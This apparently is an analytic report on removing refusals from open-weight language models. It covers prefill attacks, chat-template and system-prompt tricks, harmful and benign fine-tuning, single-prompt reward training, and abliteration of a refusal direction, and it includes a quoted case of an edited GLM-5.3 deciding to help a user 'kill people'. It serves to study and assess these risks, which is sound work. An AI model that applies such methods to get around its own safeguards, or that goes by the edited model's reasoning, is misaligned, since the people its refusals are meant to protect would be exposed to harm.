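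The largest test so far is by the research institute FAR.AI. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried 23 kinds of opening on 50 open-weight models, with five versions of each opening per request. The 179 requests were unambiguously harmful, and an answer counted only if two automated judges both rated it as strong help. They found that:

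- the best single kind of opening succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7, an earlier relative of the GLM-5.3 that hackers' tuners later altered, and on more than 90% for several other leading models;
- an attacker who could try all 23 kinds succeeded on nearly every request to nearly every model, and on 75% even for the thinking version of Qwen3-Next, the most resistant of the large recent models;
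- bigger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

These rates allow up to 115 attempts per request, which favors the attacker. With the same number of attempts but no prefilling, DeepSeek-R1 still complied with 83% of requests. Prefilling added little for that model but greatly increased compliance in models such as Kimi K2 Thinking that were otherwise good at refusing.

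The success rate depends heavily on what the opening contains. A generic phrase of agreement worked on 19.6% of requests on average across six leading models. Naming the subject of the request raised that to 47.1%, and the best of the more elaborate openings reached 73.7%.

Many reasoning models wrote out the harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues count this as a success for the attacker, which is right when the attacker runs the model at home and can read the reasoning. It would be less of a success against a provider that hides the reasoning from its customers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B was much more resistant when the researchers prefilled its reasoning, complying with 25% of requests, but it complied with at least 99% when they bypassed the reasoning. Bypassing it also lowered the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems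 from 96.2% by between 10 and 54 percentage points. That would matter more for a task that needs careful thought than for one that needs only facts. An opening tailored to the model avoided most of the loss and still worked on 92.2% of requests.

The requests in this study were mostly general, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The study shows that the models stopped refusing, but it gives much less evidence about whether their help would have worked.

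*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) reports far lower figures. It tested prefilling on ordinary models and on models with two added defences, TAR and SEAM. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that refusals survive them. SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning wreck the model's general performance. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of harmful requests, without and then with prefilling.

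| Version of the model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13% → 20% | 5% → 10% | 7% → 11% |
| With SEAM | 2% → 6% | 0% → 7% | 1% → 10% |
| With TAR | 5% → 9% | 4% → 13% | 29% → 27% |

Smaller models were more exposed. On BeaverTails, prefilling raised the rate from 15% to 30% for a Llama model with 1 billion weights and from 16% to 37% for one with 3 billion. The rate rose most, from 1% to 34%, in a small Qwen model protected by SEAM, but fell slightly, from 30% to 27%, in the same model without SEAM. The paper's abstract reports a range of 16% to 96% for its attacks on defended models, but the high end comes from editing the weights, and prefilling alone had a modest effect.

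Kuo and colleagues used one fixed, generic opening for every request, a kind that Struppek and colleagues found weak. This probably explains much of the gap between the two studies, along with differences in the number of attempts, the requests and the judges. The May figures are best read as what an attacker can get with little effort. Kuo and colleagues also gave a small Gemma model a further round of training, designed mainly to resist weight editing. This cut the success rate of prefilling from 20% to 5%, but the model went from refusing no harmless requests to refusing 11% of them.

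### The chat template

A model learns to refuse in conversations formatted with one chat template, so changing the format can weaken its refusals. Text with altered or missing template markers resembles the training examples less closely and may look more like an ordinary document, which a language model will readily continue.

*ChatBug* (2024) describes two attacks of this kind. One alters the expected format, and the other inserts tokens into the part of the text reserved for the model's reply, which is a form of prefilling. The paper argues that any user who knows the template can exploit the weakness. That is true of anyone who runs the model themselves, since they can edit the template. But on a hosted service, the provider normally applies the template and can prevent text in customers' messages from being read as template markers.

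Templates can strengthen refusals as well. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that combining a safety-focused template with a safety-focused system prompt raised the refusal rate for malicious requests by 12.5% on average, and the models still answered every harmless test request. A template can also hide harmful instructions from the people who use the model.

### The system prompt

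Developers train models to give weight to the system prompt because the same model may serve both a children's tutoring app and a computer security firm, and the right answer to a question can differ between them. The model cannot independently check the system prompt's claims, so falsely stating that every user is an authorised tester can make a harmful request look legitimate.

Ordinary users of an app can't edit its system prompt, but API customers can, and the sellers of Nytheon AI and Kriminal seem to have needed only that access. An insider can change the prompt for every user at once, as happened with Grok in May 2025. Someone who has the model's weights can also delete the prompt. For example, a person running a Llama 2 chat model at home could leave out Meta's official system prompt, which focused on safety.

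The safety-minded prompt and template together produced a 12.5% gain, which gives a rough idea of how much such text can add. Deleting a safety prompt won't necessarily cause an equal loss, and a prompt written to persuade the model to comply may do more damage than having no prompt.

### Filters that customers can adjust

A filter is a system separate from the model that scores the customer's message or the model's reply and blocks it if the score is too high. Loosening a filter doesn't change the model's own refusals, but it makes harmful content more likely to get through when the model fails to refuse.

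Google's Gemini API divides control over safeguards between Google and its customers. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes two layers. Customers cannot turn off or change the first, which covers severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. They can choose how strict to make the second, which covers harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example of a video game developer who wants to allow more dangerous content in the game's dialogue.

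According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the second layer is off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, so a malicious customer doesn't need to switch it off. Google leaves it off because it considers the models themselves safe enough for most uses. A customer who keeps the default settings therefore relies on the model's refusals and the fixed layer.

### What a provider can forbid

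An API provider can block any of these methods by refusing the request. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* used to recommend prefilling as a powerful technique for controlling format and keeping Claude in character, although it was unavailable when the model used extended reasoning. Claude 4.6 and later models don't accept prefilling, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software company's release note. On Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic's API also returns an error if a customer sets the temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Anthropic may have had other reasons for these restrictions, but each takes an option away from a malicious customer.

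Even if a provider fixes the temperature, an attacker can send the same request repeatedly. In the hypothetical case, asking a hundred times at a temperature of 1 would yield at least one compliant answer about 84% of the time. However, the provider can notice a hundred near-identical harmful requests and close the account.

Someone who has downloaded the weights controls all of these settings and can run the model without filters, so none of this constrains them. Howard and colleagues built a method that checks whether a model would refuse at a low temperature and, if so, returns that refusal. It raised the share of refusals that survived at a temperature of 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%. The method helps an honest company that wants varied output, but a malicious tuner would not install it.

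The developer's remaining option is to train the model, before releasing its weights, to keep refusing under bad settings. Qi and colleagues did this on a small scale by fine-tuning the Llama 2 7B chat model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then breaks off into a refusal, mixed with ordinary harmless examples. Prefilling forty tokens then succeeded 4.5% of the time instead of 57%. The success rate of the sampling attack by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues fell from 84.3% to 1.0% on the requests used in their study. The model lost little of its general quality. But it still complied with harmful requests after the researchers fine-tuned it on harmful examples, which anyone with the weights can do.

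## How little fine-tuning does it take to remove refusals?

In 2023, researchers removed most of the refusals from one of OpenAI's commercial models with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Researchers have since removed refusals from a model with 70 billion weights for a few dollars, and have found a way to remove them without writing any example answers. Refusals take so little fine-tuning to remove because they depend mostly on the first few words of a reply, which a small change in the weights can alter.

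### How training on examples works

In supervised fine-tuning, the tuner supplies pairs, each made up of a request and the answer the tuner wants. The software feeds the request and answer to the model and looks up the probability, p, that the model gave to each token of the answer, given everything before it. The loss for that token is the negative of the natural logarithm of p, and the loss for the whole answer is the sum over its tokens:

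loss = −ln(p₁) − ln(p₂) − … − ln(pₙ)

Suppose a refusal-trained model gives a compliant opening a probability of 1%. The loss on that opening is −ln(0.01), or 4.61. If training raises the probability to 90%, the loss falls to −ln(0.90), or 0.11.

To lower the loss, the software calculates a slope for every weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then adjusts each weight in the opposite direction:

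new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. The adjustment is strongest where the model is furthest from the wanted answer, because the slope of the loss with respect to the wanted token's score is p − 1, where p is the token's probability. The slope is −0.99 when p is 1% and only −0.10 when p is 90%. A model that almost always refuses therefore gets a strong push away from refusing on the first step.

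Raising the probability of a compliant opening from 1% to 90% means raising its score by about 6.8 points relative to the alternatives. A model computes each score by multiplying thousands of internal numbers by weights and adding up the results, so small changes to many weights can add up to that much. In a simplified case with 4,096 internal numbers, each either 1 or −1, changing every weight by just 0.0017 in the right direction adds about 7 points. For a request that produces an unrelated pattern of numbers, most of these changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only about 0.1. Real fine-tuning spreads the change over many layers, but the same arithmetic helps explain how a few examples can affect harmful requests in general, which produce similar patterns, while leaving most other answers alone.

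The way developers train refusals also makes them easier to remove. The prefilling experiments showed that a model that has begun a harmful answer will usually continue it. Fine-tuning that changes only the opening can therefore be enough to produce the rest of the answer, which the model could already write.

### The experiments of 2023

Three groups reported in October 2023 that they had removed refusals this way. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and Llama 2 7B Chat on their own machines. They tested the models on 330 requests that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the team counted only the 5s as harmful.

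In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tuned eight open-weight models from five organisations on 100 question-and-answer pairs. They tested the models with 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, subjects they had left out of the training data.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model by training a LoRA adapter. They stored the original weights in 8 bits each so that all 70 billion fitted on a single chip.

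| Study | Model | Examples | Cost | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Under $0.20 | Answers with the worst score: 1.8% → 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 10 | Five updates of the weights | Answers with the worst score: 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 100 | One hour on one chip | Unsafe answers: 0.0% → 98.5% |
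| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2 70B Chat | Not published | Under $200, including making the data | Refusals: 95% → 0.6% |

Every method in the table worked on models whose developers had put a lot of effort into safety. The last column mixes three measures, so you can't tell from the table which method worked best.

Adding more examples soon made little difference. In the study by Qi and colleagues, the rate of harmful answers from Llama 2 7B rose from 50.0% with ten examples to 80.3% with 50, but was 80.0% with 100. Yang and colleagues got unsafe answers from Llama 2 13B to 93.0% of questions after 50 examples and 99.5% after 100. Although they trained the model only on single questions in English, it also gave unsafe answers to 98.5% of the same test questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French.

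A model that doesn't refuse may still give useless answers, and the three studies checked for this to different degrees. Yang and colleagues had two people read answers from the 13B model, and the readers rated 76% of them extremely harmful. Lermen and colleagues had a person read all 886 answers from their tuned model, but mainly to count refusals that the software had missed. They also found that tuning was clearly more reliable than a simple jailbreak, which the unaltered Llama 2 models still refused 35% to 55% of the time.

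Yang and colleagues contrast their 100 examples with the roughly 100,000 that Meta used for safety training. The comparison is a little unfair to Meta, because refusal training has to teach a model which requests to refuse and which to answer, including many that look alike. A tuner who wants the model to answer everything doesn't need to teach that distinction.

The cost soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the refusals from Llama 3 8B in five minutes for less than $0.50, and from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. These prices cover only renting the chip. The $200 reported by Lermen and colleagues was an upper limit that also covered making the training data, so the true fall in cost was less than eightyfold. The tuner has to pay only once, because the resulting adapter takes up less than 100 megabytes and anyone with a copy of Llama 3 can add it.

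### Harmless data can weaken refusals too

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on ordinary data, as a customer with no harmful intent might. After one pass through Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday instructions and answers, the share of test requests that got the most harmful kind of answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B. Fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the share much more.

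The most thorough follow-up is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* by Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned eight models with 8 to 32 billion weights on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, weakened refusals in all 21 of the runs that used it to train LoRA adapters for the seven main models, while school mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect. A likely reason is that general instructions train a model to start every reply by doing what the user asked, and they resemble harmful requests much more than sums or exam questions do.

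Chance also mattered, as runs that differed only in their random starting point ended up as much as 26 points apart. Updating all the weights did more damage than training an adapter. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of complying with harmful requests from 0.7% to between 54% and 84%.

To see what had changed inside the models, Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it to the tuned copies. At the last token of the request, the classifier still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 copies, including those that complied with most harmful requests. But at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, the separation in models with weakened refusals was typically only 38% of its original size. Separation here means the gap between the two groups' average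 scores divided by the spread within each group.

So the model still encoded the difference between harmful and harmless requests after fine-tuning, but the signal was weaker at the point where the model starts to answer, which is also where prefilling takes effect. However, the classifier can only show that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

In their May 2026 survey, Li and colleagues got a different result from the same kind of data. They trained two smaller models on 5,000 Alpaca examples with ordinary LoRA. Llama 3.2 3B then refused 95% of harmful requests, up from 82%, and Qwen3 4B barely changed. Li and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miscount a reply that begins with an apology and then helps anyway, as Yang and colleagues had seen models do. Cao and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they had two language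 models judge each answer, and the two almost always agreed on whether it complied. But the disagreement is a good reason not to assume that every harmless fine-tune makes a model less safe.

### Rewards instead of example answers

Collecting harmful answers takes some work, and a model trained to imitate another writer's text can lose some of its own skill. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems. The tuner supplies requests and a way of grading whatever the model writes, and training proceeds in a loop:

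1. The model writes several answers to the same request.
2. A grader, usually another language model, gives each answer a reward.
3. The software compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

A common version, called GRPO, measures how good an answer is relative to its group:

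advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model writes ten answers to a harmful request, and the grader gives a reward of 1 to the only compliant answer and 0 to the nine refusals. The average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the compliant answer has an advantage of 3 and each refusal has an advantage of −0.33. Training then strongly favours the compliant answer. Developers use the same procedure to make models safer, and an attacker only has to change the grading to remove refusals.

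If all ten answers are equally clear refusals, every reward matches the average and the model learns nothing about complying. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) notes that GRPO in general can only reinforce behaviour the model already produces. A model that complies 1% of the time would produce at least one compliant answer in only about 10% of groups of ten. A grader that gives partial credit can help the tuner, because a hesitant refusal with some useful detail scores higher than a flat one.

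The comparison from *Token Buncher* described earlier gave both kinds of training the same computing budget. Models trained by reward lost 25.2% less general ability than models trained on examples, and did 50.1% better on harder questions that require specialist knowledge of dangerous subjects. Existing defences barely helped against training by reward, since their designers had mostly prepared for training on examples.

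Reinforcement learning needs less data, but it is harder to set up and requires the model to write many answers and something else to grade them. *Token Buncher* therefore assumes an attacker with some expertise in machine learning and enough computing power to fine-tune the model, but not enough to train one from scratch.

### Can a single prompt remove a model's refusals?

In *GRP-Obliteration* (2026), Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft report that tuning on a single prompt was enough to remove the safeguards of 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion weights. The prompt was a fairly mild request for a fake news article, but the tuned models also complied with requests about violence, fraud and many other subjects.

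The claim is accurate, but the prompt removes a model's refusals only through training, not when someone simply sends it to the model. The researchers used it as their only training request, had the model answer it repeatedly, and had GPT-4.1 grade every answer. They also adjusted the training settings for each family of models to avoid damaging them. The tuner writes one sentence, but the model and the grader produce much more training material from it.

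The prompt was mild, which probably helped. Before any tuning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B already complied with about 20% of fake news requests in one of the tests, so the training had some compliant responses to reinforce. A request that the model always refused would have been a much worse starting point.

Attack success rates for GPT-OSS 20B depend heavily on the test. The table gives them for the original model, the version trained on one prompt, and a version trained on a larger set.

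| Test | Original | One prompt | Larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench | 13% | 93% | 91% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 94% | 86% |
| HarmBench | 0% | 96% | 87% |
| JailbreakBench | 0% | 91% | 77% |
| StrongREJECT | 0% | 46% | 61% |

The single prompt did better than the larger set on four of the tests and clearly worse on StrongREJECT, the one that also scores how specific and convincing an answer is. The model may have learned from one prompt to stop refusing without learning to give equally useful answers on other subjects. The most quoted figure, 93%, comes from Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of request. Some are as mild as medical and legal advice, and the original model already answered many of those.

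Across all 15 models, Russinovich and colleagues multiplied the attack success rate by the share of general ability that the model kept. Training on one prompt scored 79% on this measure, compared with 81% for training on the larger set and 69% for published models whose makers had edited the weights directly.

They also asked a Gemma model to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9. Its average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96 after tuning. Cao and colleagues found that tuned models still distinguish harmful requests internally. The two findings could both be true, because the model writes the rating as output, and its output can change even if the internal distinction doesn't. The two teams also trained their models for different purposes. One rewarded harmful answers, while the other used only harmless data.

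Microsoft (2026) cautions in a blog post about the method that safety training still reduces harmful output in many real deployments. That is true wherever users can't retrain the model, but it offers little reassurance about a model that anyone can download. The researchers themselves chose not to publish their code.

### Fine-tuning services for closed models

A customer who fine-tunes a closed model has to send the training data to the provider, so the provider can screen the data, add its own safety examples, test the finished model before the customer can use it, and monitor how the customer uses it.

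Data screening was weak in 2023. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's general moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. The screening built into the fine-tuning service stopped none of them. But when GPT-4 was given the usage policy and asked to judge the same examples, it gave all 100 the worst possible score, so OpenAI had a model that could have caught this crude attack. The researchers told the company about their results before publishing them. These figures are three years old and are weak evidence of how well providers screen data today.

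Adding safety examples also helped. When the team mixed 100 examples of refusals into the 100 harmful ones, the share of the most harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. A provider can add safety examples to every customer's tuning data, but someone tuning a downloaded model would leave them out.

Researchers have nevertheless got harmful fine-tuning past both data screening and safety tests of the finished model. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (July 2025), which examined both open and closed models, concluded that releasing any model that people can fine-tune amounts to releasing an equally capable "evil twin" without safeguards. This is a fair description for open-weight models but goes too far for hosted ones, because the provider still runs the fine-tuned model on its own servers, can read what the customer asks it and can switch it off.

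These services now offer reinforcement learning as well as training on examples. *Token Buncher* lists reinforcement learning services from OpenAI, Amazon and Thinking Machines. Their customers may not need to upload any harmful answers, so the provider also has to examine the requests and the grading method.

### Is it always this easy?

The abstract of the May 2026 survey by Li and colleagues reports that the success of attacks depends heavily on the model and doesn't rise steadily with its size. The evidence on size comes mostly from attempts to plant hidden behaviour in models with 1 to 4 billion weights. In one test, attempts to make models mention a fast-food brand in ordinary answers succeeded 4.0% of the time with the smallest model, 7.4% with the middle one and 6.2% with the largest. Teaching a model a new habit is a different task from stopping it from refusing, so these results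 may not mean that some models hold on to their refusals.

When Li and colleagues did try to remove refusals, they largely succeeded. After training on data that was 5% harmful examples, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 96% of harmful requests and Qwen3 4B with 94%. An attack designed for fine-tuning services cut refusals from 74% to 6% in the Llama model and from 100% to 22% in the Qwen model. The Qwen model kept more of its refusals, but the test had only 50 requests, so the difference is eight answers. Before any tuning, the Llama model refused 74% of requests in this test and 82% in another, which suggests how imprecise such small tests are.

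Other studies also found that some models lose their refusals more easily than others. *Safe LoRA* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B needed a higher learning rate than Llama 2 7B before it lost its refusals, even though Llama 3 was less safe to begin with. Cao and colleagues found that the same short course of harmless training raised compliance to at most 34% for Qwen3 8B, 36% for Qwen3 14B and 22% for Qwen3 32B. Larger models may therefore be somewhat less prone to accidental damage. A deliberate tuner can overcome this by using harmful examples or training for longer, and Lermen and colleagues easily removed refusals from Llama 2 models of every size up to 70 billion weights.

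The leading open-weight models of 2026 are much larger than any of these, so tuning them takes more memory and money. The altered GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face shows that this doesn't stop everyone. In these studies, models differed in how much training it took to remove their refusals, but no ordinary model withstood a determined attempt.

### What happens to general ability

In most of the studies, tuned models did about as well as the originals on standard tests. Yang and colleagues tested all eight of their models on knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and language. The average score fell by at most 1 percentage point, and for one model it rose by 2.6 points. Some individual scores fell more than the average, including mathematics scores, which dropped 2 to 3 points for three of the models. The 70B model tuned by Lermen and colleagues scored 63% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared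 with 62% before tuning.

These results seem at odds with *Token Buncher*, where training on harmful examples did noticeable damage. The amount of training probably explains some of the difference. Yang and colleagues found that their models became less helpful as training went on, so a tuner who stops early keeps more of the model's original ability. Multiple-choice exams may also miss damage that would show up in longer work, since the model only has to pick an answer.

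Reinforcement learning also has side effects. Russinovich and colleagues report that their models typically stayed within a few percent of their original ability. But when they trained GPT-OSS 20B on the single prompt, its score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 69% to 59%, while its mathematics score rose from 79% to 82%. Such a loss would hardly affect someone asking one question, but it could matter to a criminal who wants the model to carry out a long series of steps exactly.

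## How are refusals removed by editing the weights directly?

A tuner who has a model's weights can remove its refusals without any training by editing the weights to suppress the internal signal that produces refusals. This is called abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". The tuner needs a way to locate that signal, but doesn't need harmful example answers or a grader. In 2024, researchers found that the signal was surprisingly easy to locate in many models.

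### Directions and projections

While a model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers, usually thousands long, for each token. This list is called an activation. Each layer calculates something from the list and adds the result back in, and after the last layer the model turns the list into scores for possible next tokens. If an early layer detects that a request is dangerous, that information has to be in these numbers for later layers to use it.

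An activation can be pictured as an arrow. Just as two numbers describe an arrow on a sheet of paper, the thousands of numbers in an activation describe an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is an arrow of length 1, used only to show which way to point. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions, with activations extending further along a concept's direction when the text involves more of that concept.

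The projection of an activation onto a direction is the part of the activation that lies along it. To find it, multiply the matching numbers, add up the products, and multiply the direction by the total. For the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8):

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

projection = 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)

what remains = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

The remainder has none of the direction left in it, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

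Suppose (2, 1) came from a harmful request and a harmless request produced (1.1, −0.2). The first extends 2 units along the direction and the second only 0.5. Subtracting each projection leaves (0.8, −0.6) in both cases. The later layers receive identical numbers for the two requests, so they can't refuse one and answer the other.

Removing one direction from an activation made of two numbers removes half of what it can express, but in a model with 4,096 numbers per token, it leaves 4,095 independent directions unchanged. A model can therefore lose its refusals and keep nearly everything else.

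### One direction in thirteen models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a refusal direction in 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They subtracted each model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Averaging cancels out most of what is specific to any one request, so the difference points roughly from "harmless" towards "harmful".

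A difference in averages doesn't prove that the direction causes refusals, so the researchers tested this in two ways. When they removed the direction from every activation, the models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which they had refused before. When they added the direction to the activations for 100 harmless requests, the models began refusing those too. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The second experiment rules out the explanation that removing the direction merely impaired the models.

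Those interventions took place while the models were running. Because a layer's output depends on its weights, someone who has the weights can instead edit them so that no layer adds anything along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues show mathematically that this edit is equivalent to intervening while the model runs. The edited model is an ordinary file that anyone can copy and run.

They then tested edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test. The table gives attack success rates. The unedited models ran with their default system prompts.

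| Model | Unedited | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The last column matters most for malicious tuning, because anyone who can edit the weights can also leave out the system prompt. The edited Llama models could still refuse, though, when the system prompt led them to. Meta's safety-focused prompt brought compliance down to 4.4% in the largest one, which would be surprising if the edit had destroyed the only route to a refusal. A further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the prompt's wording isn't the whole explanation, and they suspect that the two families respond differently to system prompts in general.

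The models kept most of their general ability. For the largest model in each of the five families, scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 percentage points, and mathematics scores moved by no more than 1.5 points either way. But all five lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which a model may also have learned to avoid discussing, so the edit could plausibly affect those answers more than others. Arditi and colleagues consider all these measures flawed, and a less careful edit may do more damage.

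Editing a model with 70 billion weights cost less than $5 in computing, about the same as fine-tuning. The advantage over fine-tuning is that the tuner doesn't have to find or write any harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues argued that their method made removing refusals only marginally easier, because fine-tuning could already do it. This was a reasonable view in 2024, before other people automated the method.

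The same direction may also help explain some jailbreaks. Arditi and colleagues studied a string of characters that made a small Qwen model comply when added to a harmful request. The string greatly weakened the refusal direction, while a random string of the same length didn't. The relevant parts of the model seem to have shifted their attention from the request to the string. They tested only one model and one string, but the result suggests that a jailbreak can suppress the same signal as abliteration, though only for one conversation rather than permanently.

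### Is there really only one direction?

The title of the 2024 paper refers to a single direction that switches refusals on and off, but finding one doesn't rule out others that do the same. The researchers described their work as proof that such a direction exists, not as a careful study of how best to find it. They also didn't know whether the direction represented refusal, harm, danger, or no concept that has a name.

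Later studies found a more complicated structure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over safety, missing abilities and vague requests. The directions differed, although those for safety and content policy were closer to one another than to the rest. Yet pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect, making it refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The proposed explanation is that all refusals share a common core, and each kind adds features that mostly affect the wording. Removing a direction left several components of refusal in place.

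*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. These families form cones, so a blend of two such directions can also control it.

One edit can still be enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model refuses whenever its total refusal signal exceeds 3, and a harmful request produces 4 units from the common core and 1 from other sources. Removing the core leaves 1, so the model complies. If the other sources produced 3.5 units, the model would still refuse after the same edit, and the tuner would have to find those sources too. Real models have no such neat threshold, but the example shows why the method can work well on one model and badly on another even if both contain a refusal direction.

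*Minionese* also summarises a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the request and another for refusal in the template tokens that follow it. Suppressing the refusal direction can leave the harmfulness direction intact. This fits the finding by Cao and colleagues that fine-tuned models which complied with harmful requests still distinguished them internally from harmless ones. Fine-tuning and abliteration are very different operations, but both seem able to stop a model from refusing requests that it still recognises as harmful.

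### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Arditi and colleagues studied models that could do little damage, but by September 2026 the same technique worked on GLM-5.3, which can build working exploits. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) breaks down the range of 64% to 100% that Fasano and colleagues gave for attacks on the model's safeguards. The model refused direct requests to attack a critical system. The researchers then tried three ways around the refusal, running each 50 times in a simulated setting.

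| Method | GLM-5.3 complied | Could a customer do this to Claude through its API? |
|---|---|---|
| Cover story: the attack is an authorised security exercise | 64% | Yes, but Claude refused |
| Prefilling: the model's reasoning opens as if it had already agreed | 92% | No, the API doesn't allow it |
| Abliteration | 100% | No, customers don't have the weights |

Abliteration and prefilling differ by only four runs out of 50. If both worked equally well, chance would produce a gap that wide about 12% of the time. Someone planning a single attack would therefore gain little from abliteration over prefilling, which costs nothing. Abliteration is more useful to someone who wants a model that complies with everyone, on any subject, without special handling.

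The researchers also ran the edited model on three public sets of harmful requests. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that the original model scored about 90% for refusal on each set. After the edit, it scored 3% on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT. The edited model therefore still refused a few requests on these wider tests, although it complied with 100% in the simulated attack. Vonk reports that its performance on science questions didn't drop, and Anthropic concluded that the edit had not significantly reduced its capabilities.

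Wright also describes a sample, published by Anthropic, of the edited model's reasoning. When a user asked for help to "kill people", the model went through ethical reasons for declining, set them aside and decided to assist. This is one example, chosen by Anthropic, and a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached an answer. But the example is what we would expect if Zhao and colleagues are right that recognising harm and refusing are separate mechanisms.

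Anthropic's edit took about 2,200 hours of chip time, or roughly $4,400 at $2 an hour. In a footnote, Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. Both figures exclude salaries. Even the lower one is at least 240 times what Arditi and colleagues paid. The model's size must account for part of the difference, since Vonk notes that GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware just to run. Trial and error probably accounts for much of the rest, since experience would cut the chip time by almost three-quarters. A fraudster who wants help with phishing emails has no reason to spend that much, but a state or a large criminal group could easily afford the one-off cost.

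Anthropic has an interest in selling competing models, but anyone with the weights and a few thousand dollars can check the measurements. The comparison with Claude deserves closer scrutiny because the cover story was the only one of the three attacks that a Claude customer could attempt. For the other two, the comparison shows only that Anthropic controls access to its model. That control is a real protection, but it doesn't show whether Claude's trained refusals are any harder to remove. Testing that would require applying the same edit to Claude's weights, which only Anthropic can do.

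Zhipu AI, called Z.ai outside China, disputes that it released GLM-5.3 carelessly. It held the weights back for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The journalists Baptista and Chen report that the company added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is stored in the weights, so a person running the model on rented chips can leave out the screening and monitoring. Anthropic's description of the release as lacking "meaningful safeguards" therefore understates Z.ai's efforts but is close to true for a determined tuner. The trained model did refuse direct requests, and it also refused in about a third of the runs that used the cover story.

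CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had already assessed the previous version. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, called that model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". CAISI has no product to sell, but it works for a government that regards Chinese AI as a rival.

### Are newer models harder to edit?

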